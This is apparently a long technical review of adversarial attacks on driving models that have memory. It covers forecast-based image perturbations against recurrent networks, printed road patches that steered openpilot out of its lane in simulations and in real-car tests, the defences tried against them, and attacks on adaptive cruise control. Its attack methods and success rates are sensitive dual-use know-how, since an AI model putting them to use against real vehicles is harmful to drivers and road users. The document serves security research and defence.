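The attacker needs the victim's parameters, some example recordings and the victim's hidden state. The attacker can compute the hidden state from the parameters, but only by following the input stream from its start. If the forecasting network can produce several possible futures, the attacker can average the loss over them. On images of digits, Joe and colleagues found that using sixteen forecasts instead of one made almost no difference, because each column of a digit nearly determines the next.

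They also tried a much cruder substitute, the IID attack (for "independent and identically distributed"), which uses inputs picked at random from past data as the future inputs. These are a poor forecast, but the attacker still uses them to calculate how the current perturbation passes through the victim's memory. In the linear recurrence above, the best perturbation does not depend on the inputs, so random inputs work as well as an accurate forecast.

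### Six data streams

Joe and colleagues tested the attacks on six tasks. Two use artificial streams, made by feeding a network images of handwritten digits (only 3s and 8s) or clothing one column at a time. In the others, a model estimates every hour whether a hospital patient will die, identifies a person from acceleration data recorded as they walk, predicts a building's electricity use from weather readings, or steers from Udacity video. The attacked models were small; the steering model had three convolutional layers followed by a 32-unit LSTM layer, and the digit model's LSTM layer had only four units.

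For the four classification tasks, an attack's score was the share of time steps at which the victim output the target label. The predictive attack reached 98% of the clairvoyant attack's score on average, and 138% of the greedy attack's. The IID attack, which uses random inputs instead of a trained forecaster, reached 93% of the predictive attack's score. Most of the advantage over the greedy attack must therefore come from knowing how the victim's memory works, and predicting the future accurately adds much less.

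Joe and colleagues also tested damaged forecasts, replacing each forecast with a mixture of 60% forecast and 40% random noise. The results support the same conclusion. The table gives the share of time steps at which the victim output the target label.

| Task | ε | Greedy | Predictive | Predictive, damaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Clothing | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
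| Hospital mortality | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Identity from walking | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Damaging the forecast weakened the attack only slightly in the first three tasks. Joe and colleagues write that the attack still performs better than the greedy one, but on walking it did worse, scoring 0.25 against the greedy attack's 0.28. For accelerations during a walk, a wrong forecast may be worse than none.

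The hospital mortality task also accounts for much of the average advantage over the greedy attack. At the budgets in the table, the predictive attack scores 63% more than the greedy attack on mortality and about 20% more on each of the other three tasks. Joe and colleagues suggest that the mortality model relies heavily on its memory, because a patient's present condition may depend on measurements from hours earlier. The greedy attack's score of 0.52 on this task is close to no effect, because if the target alternates evenly between "will die" and "will survive", a model that always gives the same answer matches it half the time.

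The hospital attack has ample time to run, since a perturbation took 0.03 seconds to compute and the records arrive hourly. However, some of the 76 values in each record are categories coded as zeros and ones. A perturbation of up to 0.15 would turn some of these into values like 0.15 or 0.85, which never occur in a genuine record, and a simple validity check would catch them. An attacker would have to leave those entries unchanged or flip them entirely, and Joe and colleagues tested neither.

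Increasing the lookahead K strengthened the attack up to a point, then weakened it. Forecasts become less accurate further into the future, so beyond some K the attacker is preparing for inputs that will not arrive. The best K therefore depends on the forecaster as well as on the victim's memory.

Joe and colleagues also rebuilt the imitation method of Gong and colleagues, in which a trained network outputs perturbations directly. They compared the attacks only on the victim's last output. The imitation attack reached 24% to 94% of the clairvoyant attack's score, depending on the task and budget, while the predictive attack reached 88% to 100%. The rebuilt version could perturb every time step instead of five, and it did better relative to its teacher than the original code, so the comparison was fair to imitation. Imitation is still faster, because the predictive attack has to solve an optimisation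 problem at every step.

### What the averages leave out about steering

The 98% is an average over the classification tasks, at the largest budget tested for each, because Joe and colleagues define the success score only for classification. For steering, they report the mean squared distance between the victim's output and targets of 1 and −1, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

An output that stayed at zero would score 1 on this measure. The score also gives a lower bound on how far the attack moved the output. If the mean squared distance is M, the average output is at least 1 − √M from zero, on the target's side. The last column of the table lists this bound.

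| Attack on the steering model | ε | Mean squared distance from target | Average output towards target, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Predictive, damaged forecast | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Predictive | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Predictive, parameters unknown | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Predictive, parameters known | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Forecasting improved the steering attack, but by much less than a reader might expect from the 138% figure. If the two groups scaled the angles the same way, the greedy attack already moved the output by more than the 0.3 that Deng and colleagues treated as a dangerous error. An attacker who only wanted to make the car swerve might not need to forecast.

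Joe and colleagues retrained the victim three times and report in an appendix how much the results varied. The predictive attack's range on steering overlaps the clairvoyant attack's, so as far as three runs can show, the claim that forecasting comes close to perfect knowledge holds for steering. The predictive and greedy ranges do not overlap, but they are close. Joe and colleagues argue that the real difference is larger than it looks, because a victim that is easier for one attack also tends to be easier for the other, with a correlation of 0.75. If that figure comes from the three retrained victims, it is weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, nearly half the time.

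The victim model may have steered poorly even without an attack. Its mean squared error on undisturbed video was 0.05. Deng and colleagues report that a model that always outputs zero has a root-mean-square error of 0.207 on the Udacity test set, which is a mean squared error of 0.043. Their convolutional models scored between 0.008 and 0.011. If the scale and the recordings were comparable, the recurrent victim steered no better than a model that always keeps the wheel straight. But the angles vary more in the data that Chernikova and colleagues used, and an error of 0.05 there would be somewhat better than keeping the wheel straight. In either case, the experiment is weak evidence about recurrent models that steer well.

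### Choosing when the error appears

The general form of the objective lets an attacker choose when to cause harm. In what Joe and colleagues call a time-window attack, the attacker aims for a wrong output during a chosen interval and the correct output at all other times. A weight τ sets how much priority the attacker gives to the correct outputs. With a high τ, the victim behaves almost normally until the window opens, but the error inside the window is smaller.

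Joe and colleagues placed the window over the last quarter of each sequence. On steering video, with ε = 0.1, the error rose after the fifteenth of twenty images, whereas the ordinary attack caused errors earlier. A monitor that checks only the steering output would detect little during the early images, even though the attacker may already be altering the hidden state.

The surprise attack maximises the difference between the largest error in the sequence and the average error. Joe and colleagues reasoned that an abrupt change in the steering angle is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size, because nobody has time to react. At ε = 0.08, the predictive attack with this objective produced a difference 2.09 times as large as the ordinary predictive and greedy attacks did.

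It is unclear how such a spike would affect a car's path. At thirty images a second, one wrong output lasts about 0.03 seconds, and a steering motor cannot turn the wheels far in that time. A controller that limits how fast the angle may change would remove much of the spike but let a slow drift through. The most damaging pattern for a real car could be quite different from the one that maximises the surprise score, and the attacker would have to model the car's motion to find it.

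### A quarter of a second per image

Computing a steering perturbation that achieved 90% of the attack's full effect took 0.25 seconds. A new image arrived about every 0.03 seconds, so the car would have processed seven or eight more images before the perturbation was ready. Joe and colleagues expected that dedicated hardware or a smaller forecasting model would make the computation fast enough to keep up with the camera.

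Faster hardware has surely helped since 2022, but the experiment used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The original Udacity frames, at 640 by 480, have 75 times as many pixels, and both the forecaster and the gradient calculation take longer on larger images.

Without a speed-up, the attacker could perturb only every eighth image. In the recurrence with factor 0.9, a push of 0.05 at every eighth step never shifts the state by more than about 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a push at every step. The predictive attack also computes perturbations for forecast images and then discards them, and using these might work better. The perturbation for the image eight steps ahead would be ready roughly when that image arrived, but it would fit the forecast image instead of the real one. Joe and colleagues did not test how much this mismatch would weaken the attack.

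The comparison also leaves out a simpler attack, the fixed perturbations of Deng and colleagues. These need no forecast, no hidden state and no computation in the car, and they worked almost every time on models without memory. Against a recurrent model, a fixed perturbation could build up in the hidden state, like the constant push in the linear example. It could also fail, because the gates respond differently to different images. Until someone compares the two attacks on the same recurrent steering model, we won't know whether forecasting images improves the attack enough to justify the added complexity.

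The steering test was open-loop, and each sequence covered only 0.67 seconds of recorded driving. Over so short a time, the recording is a fair approximation of reality, since even a brisk swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, moves a car less than half a metre. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the car would leave its lane. The target also switched between 1 and −1 within each sequence, so the two halves of the manoeuvre would partly cancel on the road.

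Forecasting would be harder in a longer, closed-loop attack, because any steering error the attacker caused would change the later camera images. A forecaster trained on normal driving would have had few training examples of a car heading off the road. The attacker would need a forecaster that takes the steering command into account.

A different kind of closed-loop attack on driving models already existed by then. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes attacks on models that drove in the driving simulator CARLA, and reports lane violations and crashes in various scenarios. The attacker used an automatic search to design physical changes to the scene and could also control the car's route. These changes stay in place while the car approaches, so the attacker does not have to compute anything between images.

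### Attacking without the parameters

The main results of Joe and colleagues all assume that the attacker knows the victim model's parameters. To relax this assumption, they trained a substitute model with the same architecture, computed the perturbations on it and applied them to the victim model. On the four classification tasks, the attack kept 63% of its score on average. It kept 88% for predicting hospital mortality but only 39% for identifying people from their walk.

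Hiding the steering model's parameters from the attacker protected it more than hiding future camera images did. When the attacker didn't know the parameters, the mean squared distance from the target steering rose from 0.30 to 0.47. This attacker had a budget of 0.06 but did worse than a greedy attacker who knew the parameters and had a budget of only 0.05.

Joe and colleagues also varied the substitute's architecture, but only for digits. When they changed the number of final layers, the attack was 45% to 61% as effective on the target as on the substitute. When they changed the size of the hidden state, it was 30% to 43% as effective. No such test covers steering, but the attack could lose much more of its effect there, as suggested by the 4% success rate that Deng and colleagues measured for attacks transferred between different convolutional steering models. However, they counted every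 deviation below 0.3 as a complete failure.

### Defences

Joe and colleagues suggest that a defender could unfold the recurrent model over a fixed number of steps and train it on attacked sequences of that length, but they did not test this. They expect it to fail against longer attacks, because error in the hidden state would keep accumulating beyond the length used in training. Resetting the hidden state at intervals would stop the accumulation but also erase useful memory and make the model less accurate.

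The problem is more serious when the memory is longer. For the linear recurrence with a factor of 0.9, training on 20 steps would cover most of the danger, because a constant push has nearly its full effect by then. With a factor of 0.99, the shift could still grow more than fivefold after step 20.

Some victim models keep training while in use. Joe and colleagues point out that the changing parameters then act like a hidden state, because each altered input affects them and they affect every later output. An attacker who knows the update rule can include the parameters in the calculation. This part of the paper is purely theoretical. In practice, such an attack might change the parameters in ways that persist after any reset of the hidden state.

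Researchers have tested steering defences only on models without memory. Deng and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the success rate of the repeated FGSM attack, for example from 59.2% to 39.3% on one model, but hardly affected the other attacks. Another defence compares the model's output on the original image with its output on a simplified copy. It detected 78% of attacks but raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. At thirty images a second, that is one or two false alarms every second, too many for the car to hand control back to the driver each time.

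Deng and colleagues also monitored the car's graphics processor. The two attacks that calculate gradients over several rounds for every image raised its use by about 17 to 36 percentage points. The other three attacks, including the two with fixed perturbations, raised it by about one point. A predictive attack running on the car's own computer should be even easier to detect this way, since it also has to run a video forecaster. An attacker who has separate hardware or uses a fixed perturbation would avoid this kind of detection.

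Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, added attention modules to a steering model to give more weight to the relevant parts of each image. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, the modules reduced the model's mean squared error from 4.76 to 2.58, which is still about fifty times its error on undisturbed images. These models also have no memory from one image to the next.

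### Memory in newer driving systems

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the recurrent steering experiment. Research has largely moved on from models that output a single steering angle, but the newer systems often have memory too. *MomADv2* (2026) describes a planner that stores past information in a state-space model, a recurrent design that updates a hidden state at every step. The planner successfully completed 24.2% of its drives in closed-loop tests, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, and its developers attribute the gain to better use of memory.

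The best recent evidence that an attacker should account for such a memory comes from object detection. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed the surface of a traffic cone so that driving systems would fail to detect the cone. They inserted it into recorded drives and tested three detectors that build an overhead map of the surroundings, one of which keeps a memory of past camera images. Earlier images can leave evidence of the cone in that memory, so the detector may still find the cone when the current image is misleading.

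Cui and colleagues compared two ways of computing the surface for this detector. Both included the altered cone in the past images, but one ran the gradient back through every update of the memory, while the other stopped it at the memory. The attack was stronger when the gradient ran through the memory. This result agrees with Joe and colleagues' finding about greedy attacks, but comes from a larger and more modern model.

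The attacker does not have to forecast anything here, because the cone stays in place. Its surface only has to work on average over many recorded approaches, which the attacker can study without time pressure. Cui and colleagues still assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. They used recorded drives, so they did not test how a car would react when the detector missed the cone.

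*Off the Rails* (2026) presents an attack on planners that generate a whole trajectory from the camera images. The attacker again has full knowledge of the model, and can aim to make the car drift steadily sideways, brake suddenly or drive on regardless of other vehicles. Each output describes the car's intended movement over the coming seconds, so even an attacker who ignores the model's memory can plan a manoeuvre by altering one output. However, the planner soon replaces that path with a new one, so the attacker has to keep the successive paths consistent.

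Work on attackers with only past data has continued mostly outside driving. In *INTARG*, for instance, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) keep a buffer of recent measurements and attack fewer than 10% of time steps, but they target a sliding-window forecaster of electricity use. For driving, *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little on how well complete camera-to-control systems withstand attacks in a closed loop. It also presents a detector that flags altered camera frames without access to the driving model's internals.

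Defenders can use forecasts too. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) predict the current map of the surroundings from earlier maps and the car's motion, then compare the prediction with what the cameras show. They first measured how much different uses of the past help when the images are noisy, scoring each by the percentage overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas. A model that used only the current images scored 15.5%, one that merged them with a recurrent memory scored 22.3%, and a forecast from the past alone scored 30.1%.

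Merging helps less because the corrupted image still enters the memory and can affect later steps. A forecast alone will miss a car that suddenly pulls into the road, so the full system of Zhuo and colleagues also takes some information from the current images, and a learned gate controls how much. An attacker could target that gate, or could alter the images from the start of the drive so that the forecasts go wrong. Zhuo and colleagues corrupted some of the past images as well as the current ones during training. This prepares the system for a damaged history, but not necessarily for one that an attacker has designed to mislead the forecaster.

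## Lane centring in openpilot: a printed patch on the road

openpilot is a driver assistance program whose source code anyone can read. The company comma.ai develops it and sells a dashboard camera unit that runs it. In a suitable car, the unit steers to keep the car in its lane and, on many models, also controls the speed. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, count more than 300 supported car models and over 10,000 users. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment.

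Because openpilot's code is public, researchers can attack a product that people use on the road. It is also a good case for studying recurrent networks, since its driving model carried a hidden state from one camera image to the next until about the end of 2022. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked three of these recurrent versions with a patterned patch on the road. Their attacker has no access to the car's data and computes nothing while the car is driving, so the attack avoids the delay of a quarter of a second per image in Joe and colleagues' method.

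### How the lane model steered the car

Sato and colleagues mainly studied openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019. Twenty times a second, its lane model took in a camera image of 512 by 256 pixels and 512 numbers that one of the model's middle layers had produced for the previous image. These numbers, called recurrent features, were the model's hidden state. The model output the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points one metre apart. Lane lines hardly change in a twentieth of a second, so a memory of earlier images makes the output steadier.

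A planner averaged these lane lines and the predicted path into a desired path, giving more weight to whichever had the higher confidence score. A controller then used model predictive control to calculate the steering angle that would best follow the desired path. An actuation step turned the steering wheel towards that angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds.

The hidden state was therefore only one of several ways earlier steps affected later ones. The controller started each calculation from its previous solution, the steering wheel turned from its previous angle, and the car moved from wherever earlier commands had taken it.

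### Why one misleading image achieves little

Suppose an attacker fools the lane model completely for one image, and the controller commands a 90° turn of the steering wheel. The actuation step can make five increments, 1.25° in total, before the next image. According to Sato and colleagues, this moves a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. If the next image is unaltered, the system starts to steer back.

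A rough calculation shows how the error grows if the deception continues. When a car drives at a constant speed v and its front wheels turn at a steady rate s, its sideways shift after t seconds is about

y = v²·s·t³ / (6·L)

where L is the distance between the axles. The limit of 0.25° per 10 milliseconds allows 25° a second at the steering wheel. With a typical steering ratio of 15, the front wheels turn at 0.029 radians a second. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph), the shift is about 0.09 millimetres after one image, 9 centimetres after half a second and 72 centimetres after a full second. An attack that lasts twice as long moves the car eight times as far.

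Slower steering would be a poor defence. By the same formula, halving the permitted steering rate lengthens the time the car takes to leave its lane by only about a quarter. Increasing that time from 0.9 to 2.5 seconds would require a limit about twenty times lower, and the system could then barely follow a bend.

The attacker has difficulty keeping the deception going. Once the car moves left, the camera sees the road from further left and at a slight angle, so the pattern looks different in every image. A pattern that works from the middle of the lane may stop working half a metre away. Sato and colleagues trace this problem to the steering limit and the car's movement, not to the network's memory. Without the limit, they argue, fooling the network on one image could turn the wheel far enough to take the car out of its lane, whether or not the network was recurrent.

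### A recording in place of the future

Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the driving software, which the attacker could get from the public code or by buying the same car. The attacker also has a recording of the target road from an earlier drive, and knows the victim car's steering ratio and the distance between its axles. The car is assumed to travel at the speed limit with no vehicle close in front. The attacker can change only the road surface, and the pattern must leave the real lane lines visible and be darker than they are.

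The recording shows the road as it looks from a car that stays in its lane. To find out what the camera would see during an attack, Sato and colleagues combined the recording with a motion model, a small set of equations that predicts a car's position and heading from its speed and steering angle. They ran the driving software on an image containing the pattern, fed the resulting steering command into the motion model, and shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match the car's new position. They repeated these steps to produce a sequence of images, each of which depends on how the car responded to the earlier ones. The attacker can then adjust the pattern to work over the whole sequence, days before the victim arrives.

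Joe and colleagues' attacker needed a learned model to forecast images because a video stream can change unpredictably. The attacker here doesn't need one, because the road doesn't move and the car's response to a steering command is easy to predict. However, the forecast can't include anything that wasn't there when the road was recorded, such as another car or a shadow.

Warping old images also distorts them. comma.ai has used a related technique to train its own models. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the artefacts get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded position, which usually limits shifts to less than 4 metres. The shifts in the attack are below 1 metre, well within that limit, although Sato and colleagues used a simpler method that treats the road as flat.

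The attacker also needs something to optimise. The obvious choice is the steering angle, as in the attacks on models that output one directly. In openpilot 0.7.0, though, the angle came from the controller, and the chain rule could not pass through the controller's calculations back to the image. Sato and colleagues therefore used the slope of the desired path:

f = Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d ahead of the car, as computed at time t, and ρₜ′ is its slope. Raising and lowering the sum bend the path in opposite directions, and the car steers with the bend because the controller follows the path. The path at time t depends on all the images up to then through the recurrent features, so the objective also accounts for the network's memory.

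### Eighty scenarios on recorded roads

Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips from comma.ai's published recordings, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once towards the left and once towards the right. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, it moved the car far enough to touch the lane line, a distance of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers and is the shortest of several official figures for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and react.

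With the faintest pattern, 97.5% of the 80 attacks succeeded, taking 0.903 seconds on average. With two stronger patterns, all of them succeeded, averaging just under 0.89 seconds. By the formula above, a car steering at the maximum permitted rate would reach the line in about 0.74 seconds on a local road at 45 mph and 0.79 seconds on a highway at 65 mph, so the attack must have kept the steering close to its limit for most of the time.

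The highway times may be too short because the motion model ignores tyre slip. At 65 mph, 0.79 seconds of turning at the maximum rate produces a sideways acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. In a simulator that modelled the tyres, the car took somewhat longer to leave its lane.

Two comparisons support the claim that the attacker has to account for the car's movement. In the first, Sato and colleagues optimised a pattern for random shifts and rotations of a single image, without simulating how the car would respond. On the largest patch area in the comparison, this pattern succeeded in 50% of scenarios, against 100% for the full method. On the smallest area, it never succeeded, while the full method succeeded in 66%. In the second, they tried painting false white lines, a stronger form of an earlier attack by Tencent researchers, who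 had misled a Tesla with stickers on a road without markings. The false lines worked in 2.5% to 54% of scenarios on roads with real lane lines.

The attack also tolerated errors in the forecast of the car's path. When random disturbances moved the car an average of 1 metre off the forecast path, 95% of the attacks still succeeded.

The type of recurrent network made little difference. Version 0.5.9 had a simple recurrent layer, while versions 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 had GRUs, whose gates should help them keep older information. The attack succeeded in every scenario against 0.5.9 and 0.7.0, and in 90% against 0.6.6. The versions also differed in size and in other layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating, but the GRUs in this working product gave no visible protection against a pattern that stays in view. A pattern computed for one version still worked on another 63% of the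 time on average.

A driver might notice the patch and take over early. Sato and colleagues showed images of it to 100 people online, without mentioning security. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before it started to affect the steering. For the two fainter patterns, the share at 2.5 seconds before the lane departure was under 15%, about the same as for a plain patch. However, the participants were looking at pictures rather than sitting in a moving car, and the study excluded anyone who would have taken over on the road without a patch.

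### From paper to a real car

All these results come from patterns that Sato and colleagues inserted into the images digitally. To test a printed one, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed comma.ai's camera unit at it. Without the pattern, the software output a steering angle of 0.9° to the right. With it, the angle was 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had calculated, and it stayed between 20° and 25° under twelve lighting conditions. So the pattern still works when it is printed and viewed through a real camera. However, the camera was stationary, so the recurrent network received the same image repeatedly, and its hidden state had time to settle in a way it would not on a moving car.

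In a driving simulator, the patch made a car running openpilot 0.6.6 hit a concrete barrier beside its lane on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. The car crashed in every run, from 18 different starting positions, after an average of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, it stayed within 2 centimetres of its normal course. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the attack works in a closed loop, because the simulator generated each image from the car's actual position. The simulated patch was longer than those in the recorded scenarios.

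The real-car test measured only how the car responds to the lane model's output under attack. Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at 28 mph along a little-used dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the lane model's live output with a sequence recorded in the simulator during an attack, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

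In the trials, neither the steering system nor the Camry's safety features stopped the car once the lane model was producing the wrong output. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane model. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never activated. The obstacles were cardboard boxes, which may be a poor test of a system designed to brake for vehicles and people.

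The trials do not show that a printed patch would have produced this output on that road. The recorded output also did not change as the Camry drifted, whereas a real lane model would have received new images and might have corrected the error. Sato and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody in the study drove a real car over a printed patch. They had no access to a private test track, and putting the patch on a public road would have been dangerous.

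### Defences

Sato and colleagues tried five ways of cleaning up the image before it reaches the lane model: compressing it, reducing the number of brightness levels, adding noise, blurring it, and passing it through a network that reconstructs ordinary road images. With strong settings, all five reduced the attack's success, but they also made the car leave its lane without an attack. At settings that left normal driving intact, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. These methods work best against faint pixel noise, and they don't remove a pattern large enough to print and see from a moving car.

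Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, accepted that the lane model would sometimes be wrong and changed how the car responded. They had noticed that the model's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch. openpilot's planner then relied more on the predicted path, but the patch had bent that path too, so the weighting meant to protect the car steered it off course.

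In their version, a drop in confidence below a threshold triggers several changes:

1. The system estimates how uncertain each lane point is. It adds the variance that the network predicts for its own output to the variance among 20 repeated runs, each with a random fifth of the network's units switched off.
2. It moves each lane line by its estimated error and steers by the resulting bounds, giving more weight to the side with less uncertainty.
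3. It looks through the last seven outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence.
4. It brakes.

On recorded highway images, with a motion model supplying the car's movement, the original openpilot drifted more than 1.5 metres. The modified system drifted 66.8% less, or roughly half a metre. In a closed-loop simulator, where braking could also take effect, the drift fell from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres. Jiao and colleagues describe this as staying within the lane, which is correct for a highway, but some of those drifts would cross the line on a narrow local road, where it is 0.285 metres away.

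The stored outputs are a form of memory that helps the defender only briefly. A departure takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 images. After seven images, every stored output comes from an image that shows the pattern at close range. The other measures last longer, but all of them depend on the drop in confidence. Jiao and colleagues tested patterns optimised to bend the path, but not patterns optimised to keep the confidence high as well, which an attacker who knew about the defence could try. The extra requirement would probably weaken the attack, though by how much is unknown.

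### From a hidden state to a two-second buffer

comma.ai has since replaced most of the software that Sato and colleagues attacked. According to its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, models that steer without reference to lane lines began to ship in 2021. The network still outputs lane lines, but only to draw them on the screen.

In version 0.9.0, comma.ai replaced the model's recurrent memory, a GRU, with a fixed number of recent feature vectors, one for each image. According to the release notes, *openpilot 0.9.0*, GRUs tend to compress the past into a summary, which made the model slow to react to sudden changes. The new model processes the stored vectors together in a way that comma.ai compares to an attention layer. An attention layer computes a weight for every stored item and passes on the weighted sum, so the network can directly use the features of an image from a second ago. In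 the same release, comma.ai limited the features to about 700 bits per image by adding random noise during training, to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the training simulator.

In the version that Goff and colleagues describe, one network extracts features from each image. A small transformer, a network built from attention layers, processes the features from the last 2 seconds and outputs the desired curvature of the car's path and the desired acceleration. *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, introduced training with a world model, a large network that uses past images and the car's movement to predict what will happen next on the road. During training, the world model also receives the recorded car's later position, and it supplies the action that the driving model should learn. In version 0.11, released in 2026, the world model also generates the training video.

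| Version | Memory of past images | Source of the steering command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.9 to 0.7.0 | Recurrent features (simple recurrent layer, later GRU) | Controller that follows a path based partly on lane lines |
| 0.9.0 | Fixed-length history | Path planned by the model |
| 0.10 | Fixed-length attention | Model, taught by a world model |
| 0.10.3 | Causal attention of variable length | Same |
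| 0.11 | Attention over 2 seconds, at 5 images a second | Same, trained entirely on generated video |

The earlier attention layer let the network reinterpret each stored image using later ones in the buffer, all of which had already been recorded. The "causal" attention in the table lets each image draw only on itself and older ones. *openpilot 0.10.3* states that the change does not affect the behaviour of the current training system but allows training with histories of different lengths.

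openpilot has thus changed from a recurrent network to a sliding-window model. An altered image can influence the network for about 2 seconds and then drops out completely. While it is in the buffer, it cannot damage the features of earlier images, as it could in a GRU by making the gates discard them. In a departure that takes 0.9 seconds, the pattern would take full effect in only four or five of the ten stored images, and older images might help the network to resist.

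The new design may not be harder to attack. comma.ai made the change so that the model would react faster to camera input, which can include a false bend in the road. The limit of 700 bits hardly constrains an attacker who only has to convey that the road turns left. The new design also removes the controller that blocked the gradient, so an attacker who knows the parameters can calculate directly how each pixel affects the desired curvature and does not need the lane-bending objective.

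The new training method might matter more than the new memory. Goff and colleagues compared a model that learned only from recordings with two that learned by driving in a simulator. The model trained on recordings had the smallest error on other recordings, but it returned to a proper position in the lane in only 5 of 24 closed-loop tests, while the other two did so in all 24. A model that can recover like this should steer back once the car has passed the patch. While the patch is in view, however, the model may get the lane's position wrong and correct in the wrong direction. The simulator also adds random noise to the steering and the images, but this doesn't train a model to handle an error that is always in the same direction.

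### Has anyone repeated the attack?

No one seems to have published a test of the printed patch on openpilot 0.9 or any later version. The 2020 results therefore apply only to a design that comma.ai has abandoned, and it is not known whether the current design is vulnerable to this attack.

Chen and colleagues come closest. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a closed-loop simulator and cite Sato and colleagues for the attack. They changed the model's curvature output directly, rather than showing the car a patch, whenever the car crossed the place where a patch would lie. They describe the change as 3%, enough to turn the steering by up to 10°. In all 120 runs without safety measures, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. Like the Camry trials, these runs show what happens after the model has been fooled, but they don't test whether a patch could fool it.

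Chen and colleagues also tested safety measures against the attack. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of the accidents, and one who reacted after 1 second prevented 78%. Adding openpilot's own limits on steering and acceleration commands brought no improvement, presumably because each command was within the limits. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented 41%, mostly because the car happened to be closing in on another vehicle and stopped before it left the lane. An LSTM that took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's prevented 40%, even though it received sensor data that the attack had not touched. The study also attacked cruise control by altering the measured distance to the car in front.

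*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) provides better physical evidence for a different attack, in which bright stripes of sunlight inside a shadow can pass for lane markings. The attack requires no knowledge of the victim's software. The researchers chose the stripes by testing them on three unrelated lane detectors. The attack worked on a miniature road in front of comma.ai's camera unit, and a real car carrying such a unit left its lane and hit a barrier. If the unit ran one of the openpilot models that no longer steer by lane lines, the stripes must have affected the planned path in some other way. Cleaning up individual images helped little, but tracking the lines over time prevented 58.5% to 68% of the false ones from being accepted. Memory can help here because the stripes appear suddenly.

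Some of openpilot's weakness may be unrelated to attacks. *LanEvil* (2024) tested ordinary hazards in a simulator, using Sato and colleagues' local-road criterion of a deviation of more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. Road damage caused such a deviation for 92% of the images. A retest would therefore need to include harmless patches and cracks for comparison. Otherwise, errors that any rough surface would cause might be attributed to the attack.

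Results from other camera-to-path systems are only weak evidence of what such a test would find. *Off the Rails* includes physical patches, which mainly caused frontal collisions. For one planner, the collision rate rose from 2.2% with a random patch to 13.6% with an optimised one, while departures from the road rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. These planners may be harder to push sideways than openpilot 0.7.0 was, or the patches may have been in the wrong place to push them sideways.

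The tools for a proper retest now exist. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot to drive in a closed loop through scenes that a neural network reconstructed from real recordings, with 433 scenes in its main test. A researcher could add a pattern to the road surface in these scenes and test how the current model responds, without the flat-road warping used in 2020 and without endangering anyone. *Lao Siji* studies only ordinary driving.

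## Adaptive cruise control: image changes computed while the car drives

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when it approaches a slower vehicle. It needs to know the distance to the car ahead and how fast the gap is closing. An attacker who makes the gap look larger than it is can cause a rear-end collision without affecting the steering.

Sato and colleagues could compute their road patch in advance because the road stays in place. In an attack on cruise control, the image of the car ahead shifts and changes size as the gap changes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore computed their image changes during the drive when they attacked openpilot in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. They also avoided printed patches because a driver might see one and take over. When they showed 30 people a picture from an earlier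 attack on cruise control, which used a large patch on the back of a truck, 80% said they would take over from the system.

### The version under attack

Zhou and colleagues tested openpilot 0.8.9. They describe its driving model as a convolutional network and mention no recurrent state, but it almost certainly had one. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, examined the model from around version 0.8.10 and found a GRU between the layers that process the image and those that produce the outputs. comma.ai did not replace the GRU until version 0.9.0.

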